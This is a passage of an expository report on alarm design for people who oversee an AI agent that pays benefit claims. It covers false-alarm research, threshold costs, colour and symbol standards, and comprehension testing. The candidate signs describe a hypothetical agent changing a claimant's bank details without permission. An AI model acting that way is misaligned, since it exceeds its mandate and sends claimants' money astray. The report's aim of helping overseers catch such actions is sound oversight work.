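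Players of this game lost two points for a needless rework, the same as for a missed fault, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when most alarms were false. In the claims office, missing a diverted payment would be far worse than spending three minutes on a check.

The second experiment added a button that showed whether an alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do their arithmetic. In the groups with predictive values of 10% and 30%, nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms any longer, and checking was the most common response in every group with a predictive value of 70% or less. The 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, while the 70% group more often acted without checking and was right on 82%. But checking took time from other work, and participants in the groups with predictive values of 50% or less completed an average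 of 61 chemical orders, down from 75 in the first experiment.

Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little in the third experiment, but adding another task in the fourth brought back the cry-wolf effect. The 10% group ignored most of its alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%.

An overseer who can open the claim and has time to read it may therefore tolerate more false alarms than the basic cry-wolf effect would lead us to expect. But a three-minute check is about 13 times as long as the slowest check in these experiments, and a predictive value of 4% is lower than any that Manzey and colleagues tested.

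### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when there is an alarm, and it should depend on the predictive value of the warnings. *Reliance* means taking no precautions when there is no alarm, which frees the overseer for other work. It should depend on the *negative predictive value*, the share of cases without a warning that are safe. With the 2% false-alarm rate, about 9,791 of the office's actions get no warning each day and only one of these is unauthorized, so the negative predictive value is 99.99%. The overseer could reasonably doubt every warning and still rely on the system when it gives none.

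Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are independent in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

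False alarms made students track the target much worse even while the alarm was silent, which would not happen if compliance and reliance were independent. Before any alarm or failure, the false-alarm group's tracking error averaged 243, while the groups with a perfect alarm or none averaged between about 100 and 130. Silence was always safe for the false-alarm group, as it was for the perfect-alarm group, but its students were apparently watching the gauge anyway.

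False alarms also reduced compliance. The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm. The miss group tracked worse than the perfect-alarm group, with an average error of 182, but responded to true alarms about as quickly, in 0.37 seconds. The false-alarm group detected failures less accurately than even the group with no alarm, though 56% of its alarms were true. Each group had only eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

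Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms also made people rely less on the system when it gave no alarm. In their first experiment, everyone in the three groups with the highest negative predictive values trusted the green light, although the share of false alarms differed greatly between them. Their experiments were not designed to isolate the effect, so the disagreement with Dixon and colleagues remains unresolved. It matters for the claims office because, if Dixon and colleagues are right, false alarms would take three minutes each and also lead the overseer to watch actions that the detector had correctly passed.

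Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more harm than misses because people notice them more easily. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites an earlier study in which both kinds of error were easy to see and had similar effects on trust. In Müller's own experiments, participants rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Their ratings depended most on where those people stood relative to the track, although the instructions said that the AI could not judge danger. An overseer might similarly lose faith in a mandate detector after it missed one very large payment, even if it was not designed to consider the amount.

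### Evidence from air traffic control and hospitals

Experienced professionals may respond to false alarms differently from students in a laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records surrounding 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five control facilities, and 47% were false. The researchers found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often.

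Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they were watching the traffic themselves and did not depend on the alarm to find the problem. An overseer who sees only the actions that trigger a sign cannot do this. The alerts were also true about half the time, and many of Manzey and colleagues' participants still responded to alarms with that level of accuracy. The study is good evidence that experts can cope with an alarm that is wrong half the time, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle one that is wrong 96% of the time.

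How many of these alerts count as nuisances also depends on how "nuisance" is defined. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, looked at how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, and estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

Hospitals have much higher alarm rates. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

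A true alarm may not require action, so *actionable* is a stricter standard than *true*. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) cites the international standard for medical alarms, which defines an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration.

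*Alarm fatigue* is the hospital term for the loss of sensitivity that comes from too many alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several alarms for low heart rate before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

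In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 99% on the general ward and 87% in intensive care required no action. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next potentially critical one. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

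Alarm fatigue could explain the slower responses, but so could workload, since a nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may be busier. Bonafide and colleagues' sample was too small to adjust for this. The nurses may also have learned, correctly, that this patient's alarms were rarely important. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that in a later study by Bonafide's team, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. So nurses were still distinguishing between alarms, at least by type.

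### Graded alarms

An alarm can help overseers tell real problems from false alarms by showing how likely it is to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such *likelihood alarms* in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a problem, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely a problem was. The graded display could improve performance on both tasks and did not necessarily demand more attention.

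*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared three versions of one detector on the chemical plant task. Each version gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of those alerts were true. The 44 participants could not check the alerts.

| System | Alert | Share true | Alerts given | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
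| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Both graded systems reduced wrong decisions, and three levels worked better than two. But the improvement came from fewer needless reworks, and missed faults did not fall significantly.

This is probably because the grading led participants to ignore most yellow alerts, and many of the real faults were among them. In the two-level system, about 14 of the 29 real faults got a red alert and the other 15 got a yellow one. Participants ignored 40 of the 52 yellow alerts, about 12 of which would have been for real faults. With the single red light, they ignored 30 alerts, about 13 of which would have been for real faults.

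People using three levels treated yellow almost like green, so they may have been reducing the display to an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. A later experiment, *Do we really need more stages?* (2020), tested this by comparing graded alarms with two ordinary ones, one with a low threshold and one with a high one. The ordinary alarm with the high threshold led to the fewest misses by person and machine together, although the detector itself missed more. As a hypothetical example, if a low threshold catches 90% of unauthorized actions but the overseer acts on only half of the true warnings, 45% of the unauthorized actions get the right response. If a high threshold catches 60% and the overseer acts on 95% of the true warnings, 57% get the right response.

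A graded sign may work better in the claims office than it did in these experiments, because the overseer can check a yellow warning before deciding. It would help most if the office set aside time to review yellow warnings, perhaps from a list at the end of the day, and kept red warnings for payments that must stop immediately.

### Limits on the number of warnings

Some industries limit the number of alarms directly. Chemical plants and refineries widely use ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a British guide. Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation, and ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, 209 warnings would average one every 2.3 minutes, well over either limit, while 19 would average one every 25 minutes. Warnings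 can also arrive in bursts, even when the average is acceptable. An overseer who needs three minutes for each check can finish only three in ten minutes, however quiet the rest of the day is.

*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a proposal for an AI monitor in intensive care, recommends that hospital staff agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. In its example, a system scores 20 patients six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. With a predictive value of 20%, about five of those need no action. A unit that will accept only two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, needs an alert rate of no more than 1.7% and a predictive value of at least 33%.

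A budget also gives a fair way to compare detectors. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) compares its model with an existing method at the same number of alarms per bed per day, measuring how many of the readings taken before a cardiac arrest each one flags. The paper counts at most one alarm per patient in each eight-hour block. The claims office could similarly combine repeated warnings about one claim, so that a single problem does not use up the budget.

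### Choosing the threshold

A warning is worth showing if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of checking it. Let p be the probability that the action is unauthorized, L the loss if nobody stops it, r the chance that the overseer's check stops it, and c the cost of the check. The rule is to warn when

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (rL).

Suppose the overseer's time costs $30 an hour, so a three-minute check costs $1.50. Suppose also that an unauthorized action costs $150 on average, including losses to claimants, and that a check stops 80% of them. The office should then warn whenever p, the probability that an action is unauthorized, is above 1.50 / (0.8 × 150) = 1.25%. This is the minimum for a warning, so the average predictive value will be higher.

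The office can turn this into a threshold in five steps.

1. It decides what counts as a true warning and estimates the base rate from a random sample of actions, including ones that triggered no sign.
2. It measures the hit rate on known or staged oversteps, since a random sample would contain very few, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary work. To be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, it needs roughly 3,000 authorized actions with no false alarm among them.
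3. It agrees on a daily budget with the overseer. Two hours of checking allows 40 warnings.
4. It works out the results of several thresholds at the real base rate.
5. It picks the threshold with the largest net saving among those that fit the budget.

Three possible thresholds for the detector in the worked example give these results. The net saving is the expected loss prevented minus the cost of the checks.

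| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Warnings per day | Predictive value | Checking time | Net saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 209 | 4% | 10.4 hours | $767 |
| 0.3% | 72% | 37 | 19% | 1.9 hours | $810 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 16 | 37% | 0.8 hours | $692 |

The middle threshold fits the budget and saves the most. Lowering it to the 2% setting would add 172 warnings a day but catch fewer than two more unauthorized actions. That is about one for every 96 added warnings (1.04%), which is below the 1.25% cut-off.

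The table assumes that the overseer checks the 209th warning as carefully as the first. If the many false alarms made the overseer careless, so that checks stopped only 50% of unauthorized actions, the net saving at the 2% setting would fall from $767 to $362. The office therefore has to measure r with real overseers at the number of warnings it plans to show. It should measure r again later, because people can get used even to true warnings.

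If the loss from each unauthorized action were larger, such as $1,500, the 2% setting would in theory save the most money. But it would require ten hours of checking, which one overseer could not do in an eight-hour shift. The office would need more overseers, a better detector or a rule that blocks the riskiest actions outright.

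## Designing the sign: colour, shape, symbol and words

When a detector's score crosses the threshold, the display has to show the overseer how urgent the problem is, which state the system is in and what to do about it. Colour and shape can convey urgency at a glance, but the system's state and the action to take have to be conveyed by the symbol and the words.

### Existing codes for colour and shape

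ISO 3864 sets the colours, shapes and layout of safety signs, and ISO 7010 applies them to its registered symbols. ANSI Z535 is the American series of safety sign standards. ISO 22324 covers colour-coded public alerts, and the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sets the colours of flight crew alerts on large aeroplanes.

| Colour | ISO 7010 safety signs | ANSI Z535 signal words | ISO 22324 public alerts | Flight deck alerts |
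|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Prohibition (circle with diagonal line) or firefighting equipment (square) | DANGER | Danger: act immediately | Warning: be aware now, respond now |
| Orange | Not used | WARNING | Available if three levels are too few | Not listed |
| Yellow or amber | Warning of a hazard (triangle) | CAUTION | Caution: prepare to act | Caution: be aware now, respond afterwards |
| Green | Safe condition, such as an exit (square or rectangle) | None of the four words here | Safe: no action | Not allowed for advisories |
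| Blue | Mandatory action (circle) | NOTICE | Information, never severity | Allowed for advisories |

Hospital alarms use flashing as well as colour. Under the alarm standard ISO 9703-1 (ISO, 1992), a red light flashing 1.4 to 2.8 times a second signals an emergency. A yellow light flashing 0.4 to 0.8 times a second signals an abnormal condition that needs a prompt response, and a steady yellow light signals a change of status. The later standard, IEC 60601-1-8, also has high, medium and low priorities. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, these depend mainly on how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could happen.

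The codes disagree most about the word "warning". An ISO 7010 warning is a yellow triangle however severe the hazard, so explosives and slippery floors get the same colour. In ANSI Z535, a WARNING is orange and ranks below DANGER. On a flight deck, a warning is red and is the highest level of alert. Aviation rules also differ from each other on green. The rule for large aeroplanes bars it from advisory alerts, while the helicopter rule, *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribes it for lights that show safe operation.

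### Whether to borrow a code made for injuries

The argument for borrowing these colours is that many overseers already know them, whereas everyone would need training before using a new palette. *Designing Dynamic Stacked Bar Charts for Alarm Semantic Levels*, an experiment on alarm displays, used red, yellow and green because that scheme dominates in industrial control, nuclear operations, aviation and medical monitoring.

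Under ANSI Z535, designers should not use DANGER or WARNING for property damage unless someone could also be hurt. A payment to the wrong account is a financial loss, so the nearest ANSI word is NOTICE, which the standard does not allow beside the triangle with an exclamation mark. A blue NOTICE panel would only weakly warn an overseer that money is about to be sent.

Borrowing could also weaken the original code. The FAA rule limits the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for purposes other than crew alerts. *CRD to NPA 2009-12* (2011), from the European aviation regulator EASA, justifies a similar limit on the grounds that crews could become desensitized to the alert colours.

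A warning sign's colour is most likely to be confused with another signal where the screen already shows other alarms. The intensive care system in *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and uses yellow and red borders for the higher risk levels. If the same screen used a yellow sign to show that the AI was uncertain, a nurse could think the patient was at moderate risk. IEC 60601-1-8 separates alarms about the patient from alarms about the equipment, and an AI sign similarly needs to show that it is about the AI rather than the patient.

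The flight deck code is the easiest of these to adapt, because it grades alerts by how soon someone must respond and does not mention injury. The claims office could use red for an unauthorized payment about to go out and amber for a draft that someone must check before deciding. It could drop DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION and put the required action at the top of the sign. A hospital would probably need a separate area of the screen for AI signs, and perhaps another colour.

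More than two levels may not help much. When researchers ask people to rate how much hazard signal words and colours suggest, DANGER and red usually come out highest. WARNING and CAUTION tend to get similar ratings, as do orange and yellow, so many people do not perceive the three steps that the standards intend. These ratings only measure what a word or colour suggests by itself, and an overseer could learn finer steps through practice. Still, two levels are a sensible start for a sign that new staff must understand, and ISO 22324 recommends using as few levels as possible.

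### Drawing uncertainty and authority

Uncertainty and authority are hard to draw because neither changes how anything looks. A draft refusal looks the same on screen whether it is right or wrong, and a change of bank details looks the same with or without permission. ISO 7010 has a prohibition sign for authority, P080, "No access for unauthorized persons", but it stands at the entrance it controls, whereas an AI agent's limits are written in a document.

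A designer can choose between a pictorial symbol, which resembles something familiar, and an abstract one, which people have to learn. Research on alarm sounds offers some evidence that resemblance helps. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* reports that hospital staff learn and remember alarms more easily when the sound represents its meaning than when it is an arbitrary tone. The Johner Institute lists examples from IEC 60601-1-8, including a heartbeat for cardiovascular alarms and a shaking pill bottle for drug delivery. The list has no representative sound for a general alarm, and abstract states may be similarly hard to represent in a picture.

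A sign can use a metaphor to picture an abstract state, but many of the obvious metaphors already have other meanings in software. A question mark usually means "help" and a magnifying glass usually means "search". An abstract symbol avoids these associations, but only people who have learned it will understand it. This is one reason radiation now has a second, more explicit red sign alongside the trefoil. Overseers are employees, so their employer can teach them a symbol, which would be impossible with every visitor to a beach.

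Another option is to draw the response. In Compliance Magazine's *ANSI Z535.3* explains that, under the American standard for safety symbols, a symbol may represent a hazard, a precaution or the result of ignoring the hazard. "Stop" is much easier to draw than "outside the mandate". But one response can suit several problems, so words would still have to name the state. According to the magazine, the standard does not settle when to use abstract symbols or when to add text.

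Adding text is the safest choice for a symbol nobody knows yet. Wiedenbeck found in 1999 that novices learning a computer application performed much better with text labels, alone or with icons, than with icons alone. Similarly, under ISO 3864, a designer should use the general sign for a category with a text message if no registered symbol fits. An office could therefore already put a triangle with an exclamation mark beside the words "Nobody tested the agent on this form". But all three AI states would then share one symbol, so an overseer would have to read the text to tell them apart.

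The sign's text should describe the claim rather than how the model works. Marai and colleagues describe a medical prediction tool that displayed a gallery of similar patients to explain its output. The people who helped build it liked the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. This is one team's experience, but an overseer with forty open claims may be just as uninterested in how the model reached its answer.

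### Sparkles and privacy icons

Software companies have already tried to give AI, an abstract idea, a common symbol. Many products now mark their AI features with the sparkle, a small four-pointed star. Cloudscape (2024), a design system for web applications, calls it the consolidated symbol for generative AI.

*All That Sparkles Is AI*, by Pozos and Schmidt, reports Google's studies of its own sparkle icon, with 2,000 participants from eight countries. People recognized that the sparkle meant AI, but they could not always tell which kind of AI it referred to or what would happen if they clicked. A microphone with a sparkle signalled an AI voice feature better than a microphone alone. Nearby text and the app's purpose also affected what people understood. Participants mainly wanted to know whether they could trust the information.

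Recognition may be weaker outside Google's products. In The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon*, Kate Kaplan of the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group says her participants agreed that the icon represented something a little special but gave "widely and wildly varied interpretations" of what that was. Designers seem to have accepted this limitation. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, tells them in its *Icon* guidance to pair its AI icons with a clear label.

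A sparkle would be a poor basis for a warning sign. Like the EU's icons for AI-generated content, it only labels where something came from. It also has the wrong tone. Pozos and Schmidt trace sparkles in branding to cleaning products, where they suggested something fresh and new.

Privacy icons had to convey an idea closer to authority, that people may refuse to let a company sell their data. The advertising industry's AdChoices icon was an early attempt. Cranor's slides, published by California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2022), show what people expected to happen if they clicked on it. With the label "AdChoices", 56% thought more ads would pop up, 45% expected a page for buying advertisements, and only 27% expected a page where they could opt out of tailored ads. With the label "Configure Ad Preferences", 42% expected more ads, 15% expected the page for buying advertisements, and 50% expected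 the opt-out page. The second label nearly doubled the share of people who understood the icon's purpose, but half still did not.

Habib, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, developed icons for the choices that California's privacy law requires. They worked in seven steps:

1. propose icons for choice, opting out and "do not sell"
2. run a first evaluation
3. refine the most promising icons
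4. test the refined icons
5. propose link texts
6. test the link texts
7. test icons and texts together

In *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, people's preferences were a poor guide to comprehension. Participants preferred a dollar sign with a slash through it for "do not sell", but without text they thought it was about money. A blue toggle, drawn as a switch with a tick and a cross, caused the fewest misconceptions, and the best pairing of icon and text was this toggle with the words "Privacy Options".

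Small changes to the drawing then undid some of this work. The California attorney general's office put its own version of the toggle in draft regulations in February 2020. *CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing* reports that people often mistook this version for a working switch, and the office removed it from the next draft in March. A company that redraws a standard AI sign to match its own style could cause a similar problem, so a standard would have to specify the exact drawing as well as the idea.

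### The browser lock and the case for marking only the abnormal state

In the 1990s, browsers began showing a lock when a page loaded over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between the browser and the website. The lock did not mean the website was honest, since a fraudster can encrypt the connection to a fake bank. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports Google's survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% thought the lock meant a secure connection and nothing more, while 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* describes British research that found just 5% of adults understood the lock's significance.

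The misreading was dangerous because many fraudulent sites also displayed the lock. Slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used the certificates that make HTTPS possible.

Survey participants also saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the lock, a neutral settings icon or nothing in the address bar.

| Address bar | Would probably continue with the order | Mentioned the lock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it |
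|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 74% | 44% | 89% |
| Settings icon | 53% | 23% | 21% |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% |

The shop was equally trustworthy in all three pictures. Respondents had learned to treat the lock as reassurance, so its absence made some of them suspicious. Only 6% mentioned the absence of a warning as an important signal. Real shoppers probably think about the lock less than survey respondents who have just been asked about trust.

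In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023), Google announced that it would replace Chrome's lock icon with a settings icon that September. The change was possible because encryption had become normal. According to the post, 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013, and by 2023 over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used it. Chrome continued to mark insecure connections.

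A green tick on every action that passes the mandate detector would repeat the problem with the lock. At the middle threshold in the worked example, 37 actions a day would get a warning and the other 9,963 would get a tick, including about three that were unauthorized. An overseer could also take a tick on a payment to mean that the payment was correct, although the detector had checked only whether the agent had permission to make it. Removing the tick later could worry overseers who had come to depend on it, as removing the lock worried some of the survey's respondents.

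If a sign marks only abnormal states, a blank screen could mean either that the detector found nothing or that it has stopped working. The Johner Institute explains that medical devices handle this by treating an alarm system failure as an alarm condition itself. The FAA rule also requires a clear indication when a flight crew has suppressed an alert. The claims office would need a separate message for a stopped detector, such as "Checks are not running", perhaps in grey, the ISO 22324 colour for "no information available".

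### Colour blindness, small sizes and screen readers

About one man in twelve of European descent has some form of colour blindness, usually affecting red and green, so a sign cannot depend on colour alone. The FAA rule requires other visual coding on displays that cannot show the colours it specifies, and ISO 22324 recommends adding text, shapes, symbols or a fixed position. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* describes an operating room display that uses green, yellow and red. Its makers used software to test it for colour blindness as part of its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration.

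Differences in brightness can help when people cannot distinguish hues. The web accessibility guidelines, WCAG, measure these differences with a contrast ratio,

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one. Typical screen versions of the ISO 3864 red, orange and yellow have luminances of about 0.08, 0.21 and 0.49. The contrast is therefore only about 2:1 between red and orange, and again between orange and yellow. WCAG asks for 3:1 between the parts of a graphic that people need to tell apart. Yellow against a white screen is also only about 2:1, so a yellow sign needs a dark outline.

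Flashing would attract attention, but *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that flashes of deep red can be dangerous even when the brightness hardly changes. Two guidelines count a red as saturated if R / (R + G + B) is at least 0.8, using linear values for the three screen colours. The typical ISO red scores about 0.9. A steady red sign avoids this risk, and its text is easier to read.

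Size limits how much detail a symbol can have. According to Har-El's *6.3.2 Visual alarm signals*, an annotated copy of the IEC 60601-1-8 clause on medical alarms, staff who must find the right machine among several should be able to recognize an alarm's priority from 4 metres. Staff should be able to read the specific problem from 1 metre or from their working position. The committee considered triangles with one, two or three curved lines for the three priorities, but according to Har-El's *Subclause 6.3.2*, members worried that these would be impossible to tell apart on many displays.

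Many software icons are just as hard to see at a distance. An icon 16 pixels high is about 4.2 mm tall on a standard 96-dot-per-inch screen. From 60 cm away, it covers about 24 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). From 4 metres, it covers only 3.6 minutes, while the smallest eye-chart letters that a person with normal vision can read cover 5. A supervisor across the room might notice a red spot but could not identify the symbol.

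A screen reader, which speaks the contents of a display, needs a text version of the sign. The overseer needs to hear the state and the action, so "red octagon" would be useless. Web pages can mark a message as an "alert", which screen readers normally announce at once, or as a "status", which they normally announce at the next pause. An alert would suit an unauthorized payment, and a status would suit a draft that can wait.

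### Three candidate signs for the claims agent

The signs below are proposals. Nobody has tested them or knows whether they would reach the pass marks that standards set for symbols.

| State | Shape and colour | Symbol | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Amber triangle with a black outline | One arrow splitting into two | CHECK THIS DRAFT. Repeated runs reached different decisions. This refusal may be wrong, and the claimant could lose income. Read the evidence before deciding. |
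| Out of distribution | Amber square with a black outline | Four identical squares inside a frame and a star outside it | DECIDE THIS CLAIM BY HAND. Nobody tested the agent on this form. It may have misread the form. Work from the original. |
| Outside the mandate | Red octagon with a white border | An arrow breaking out of a closed ring | STOP THIS PAYMENT. The agent changed the bank details without permission. The money may go to the wrong person. Keep the payment on hold and look for other changes. |

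Each sign has its own outline, so an overseer who cannot distinguish red from amber can still tell the signs apart. The octagon comes from road signs, and drivers in many countries know it as "stop". If the office already holds every payment until the overseer releases it, the third sign may not need to be red, since no payment will go out while the overseer reads the sign.

The capitalized heading, shape, colour and symbol would stay the same on every product, while the sentences below the heading would vary. These sentences could follow aviation guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), which calls for a general heading, the specific subsystem and the nature of the condition, so that the crew can find the right checklist. The agent should not write the sentences, for the same reason that a detector should not rely only on the agent's own report. They should state only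 what the detector measured. A semantic entropy detector measures whether repeated drafts disagree, so the first sign should not give the conflicting medical letters as the cause unless a separate check has found the conflict.

Overseers could misread all three signs. The splitting arrow could suggest that either decision is acceptable. The star outside the frame could make the claimant seem suspicious, which would be harmful when only the hospital's form is unusual. The third sign does not use the phrase "not authorized" because computers usually show it to people who lack permission themselves, and an overseer might think they were not allowed to stop the payment.

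When one claim triggers two signs, designers need to decide which appears first. The FAA rule requires them to rank alerts by urgency, and the medical standard generally requires the display to be able to show each condition present. The claims office could put the red sign first and list the amber ones below it. If both amber signs apply, "Decide this claim by hand" should come first, because someone deciding the claim by hand doesn't need to check the draft.

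## Testing whether overseers understand the sign

The three candidate signs make sense to their designer, who already knows what each one means. In a comprehension test, testers show a symbol to people who do not already know its meaning, ask them what they think it means, and score their written answers.

### The ISO procedure

The usual method is ISO 9186-1:2014, which aims for symbols that people can understand without any text. A test has seven steps.

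1. The designers choose the versions of each symbol, called *variants*, that they want to test. ISO recommends no more than three for any one referent.
2. They divide the variants into sets. A set can cover up to 15 referents but contains only one variant of each, so nobody sees two drawings of the same idea.
3. They give each variant its own page and describe where people would normally see it, such as "at an airport". ISO prefers a photograph of the place, provided that it does not give away the meaning.
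4. They write an instruction page that explains any code of colours and shapes, such as yellow for warnings. An example page shows a familiar symbol with the answers filled in.
5. They shuffle the pages. If 50 people take the test, no more than five should see the symbols in the same order.
6. Each person answers the question "What do you think this symbol means?" or writes "Don't know". If the symbol calls for an action, the person also answers "What action should you take in response to this symbol?"
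7. The testers sort the answers into categories and calculate the percentage of correct answers for each variant.

Suppose the claims office has three variants of each of its three symbols. It needs three sets of three symbols, and 150 people if 50 are to see each variant. With so few symbols in a set, someone who has just written "the AI is unsure" about one might guess what the next one means by contrast. Adding 12 ordinary software symbols to each set would make such guessing harder and keep the set within the limit of 15.

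Testers could describe the setting as "on the screen where you supervise an AI agent that pays benefit claims". A screenshot with the new account number highlighted would give away the answer. ISO's default is a symbol at least 28 mm across, but if people will see a smaller one in use, testers have to show it at its real size. Large, crisp drawings could make a tiny software icon seem much clearer than it is.

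### When people do not know the referent

Someone who doesn't know that an AI system can receive inputs unlike its test data may write "Don't know" however good the drawing is. ISO 9186-3:2014 addresses this by teaching people the referents before showing them the symbols. Once they have demonstrated that they know the referents, they see each symbol beside a list of them and choose the one it represents. Every question includes the option "none of these", which is sometimes correct, so that an overseer who recognizes two of the three AI symbols can't work out the third by elimination.

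This method suits overseers better than the first one because their employer can explain the three states before they start work. But picking a meaning from a list is easier than recalling it during a shift. The office could use the matching test to choose among variants, then ask trained overseers the open questions before adopting the chosen variant.

Another part of the standard, ISO 9186-2, describes how to test whether people can identify the elements of a symbol. This helps explain why a symbol failed. If people mistake the arrow breaking out of a ring for the letter Q, a clearer drawing may be enough. If they see the arrow and the ring but cannot tell what they mean, the designer needs a different idea.

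ISO 9186:2001 also had a quicker test, the *judgement test*, for narrowing down a large number of variants. People saw all the variants for a referent on one sheet, were told the intended meaning, and estimated what percentage of the population would understand each one. ISO required at least 50 people in each of at least two countries. The test's weakness is that people already know the intended meaning when they estimate how many others will understand it.

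Ugaya Mazza, Xavier Fadrique and colleagues (2023) used a judgement test on 12 symbols in *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements to Facilitate Communication*. The symbols stand for things that software does out of sight, so they closely match the AI states. A symbol needed an average estimate above 87% to be accepted, and any below 47% was rejected. None was accepted, and seven were rejected. The symbol for an app using the microphone scored highest, at 62.8%, and the symbol for the more abstract idea that an app is collecting data scored lowest.

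The same symbols still seemed useful. People whose privacy agreement began with them answered 86% of questions about the agreement correctly, compared with 73% for people who had only the text. But the symbols also summarized the agreement, and no group received a summary in words, so the higher score may have come from having a summary rather than from the pictures.

### Pass marks

ISO 9186-1 lets the organizations that adopt symbols set the pass mark. Researchers usually cite either ISO 3864, which sets it at 67% correct answers, or ANSI Z535.3, which sets it at 85% correct with no more than 5% *critical confusions*. These are answers that give the opposite of the intended meaning or are wrong in a way that could lead to harm.

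The second mark's origin is less clear than its usual label suggests. In *Symbols for Industrial Safety*, Collins, Lerner and Pierman (1982) credited both the 85% and the 5% to ISO, by way of an Australian standard. They treated the figures as an arbitrary point for discussion and noted that 85% might be too low for a severe hazard.

Other symbols may be unable to reach 85% comprehension. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), the instructions for a test of redrawn ANSI symbols, warned that the general public was very unlikely to reach that level for radiation, biohazards, radio frequencies or lasers, because these hazards are unfamiliar in many places and may have no concrete picture. Both reasons also apply to the AI states.

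A symbol that fails a comprehension test can still be used with words. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of safety guidance, the 2002 edition of ANSI Z535.3 required a word message beside any symbol that had not been shown to be understandable, and recommended that employers train people to recognize symbols. The current edition dates from 2022.

### Marking the answers

Whether a symbol passes can depend on how the testers score partly correct answers. Collins and colleagues tested a symbol meaning "use the stairs, not the elevator, in a fire". Only 22.3% of industrial employees gave the full meaning, but 90.4% were at least partly correct, often with an answer like "fire exit".

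ISO 9186:2001 gave part marks. As Rostamzadeh, Abouhossein and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, describe the method, judges decided how likely it was that each person had understood the symbol:

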